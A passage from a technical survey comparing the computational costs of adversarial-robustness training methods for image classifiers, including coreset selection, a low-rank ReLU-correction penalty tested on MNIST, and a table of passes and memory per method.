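EasyCore beats random choice at every subset size, but shortening training by using fewer images still lowers robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 40% to 60% of the images adds 3.5 points.

A rival method that chooses a new subset every 20 epochs did better than EasyCore on CIFAR-10 with 5% or 20% of the images, and worse on CIFAR-100 at every subset size. It took about twice as long as EasyCore with 5% of the images, and 8% longer with 60% of them. These ratios exclude the preparatory training that both methods need.

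Preparing the scores can use up much of the saving from training on fewer images. Ramesh and colleagues used ten attack steps in training, which takes 22 passes per image in each epoch, or 2,200 over 100 epochs. Keeping 60% of the images reduces the average to 1,320. If the scoring network also trains for 100 epochs, training it and scoring the images add about 400 passes, which reduces the saving from 40% to 22%. The scores are most worthwhile when they can be reused for several networks, which Ramesh and colleagues argue is possible because the ranking depends mainly on the dataset.

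### Avoiding input gradients

The low-rank expansion method by Johnson and Rim uses information already available from the forward pass. A ReLU layer turns a hidden vector such as (3, −4) into (3, 0), which is the same as adding a correction of (0, 4). The method sends each layer's correction through the remaining layers without their ReLUs to get a possible change in the logits. Training then penalises the network if adding a multiple of this change to its logits would make the current prediction less likely.

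Each correction corresponds to a direction in the input, and these directions seem to contribute to the success of attacks. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations fooled a standard network on 28.01% of the images. Removing the parts of the perturbations that lay along these directions reduced that rate to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

The penalty takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, and training with it takes 8.7 times less computation than training with 40-step PGD. This ratio is lower than 40/2.8 ≈ 14, presumably because both training totals include the ordinary weight update.

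This advantage may not carry over to deep networks. Each layer's correction has to pass through all the later layers, so a 50-layer network would need about 25 extra forward passes, whereas seven-step adversarial training takes only 16 passes in total. Max-pooling, a common operation that keeps the largest value in each small patch, adds more computation because the method has to rewrite it as extra ReLU layers. Johnson and Rim tested the method only on MNIST and do not claim that it works at higher resolutions.

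### Costs side by side

In the table, K is the number of classes and n is the number of attack steps. An asterisk marks a figure that was calculated rather than taken from a published count or measurement.

| Method | Passes per batch | Extra memory | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | None | Nothing |
| Loss-gradient penalty, double backpropagation | 5 | Up to as much as the stored layer outputs* | The strongest attack, by the slope of the loss at the image |
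| Loss-gradient penalty, finite differences | 5* | Layer outputs for a second batch, or none with a sixth pass* | The gradient norm, by a change in loss over a short step |
| Jacobian penalty, exact | At least K + 1, before differentiating the penalty* | Up to K times the stored layer outputs* | The strongest attack, by the size of the Jacobian |
| Jacobian penalty, one random vector | 5* | Up to as much as the stored layer outputs* | The Frobenius norm, by one random combination of logits |
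| FGSM training | 4* | Almost none* | The strongest attack, by one signed step |
| PGD training | 2(n + 1)* | Almost none* | The strongest attack, by n steps |
| One-off augmentation, one altered copy per image | 4 per original batch, plus 2n once* | Disk space for the copy* | An attack on the current model, by an attack on an older one |
| Low-rank expansion | 2, plus about half a forward pass per layer* | Layer outputs from the extra forward passes* | The most damaging directions, by corrections from the ReLUs |
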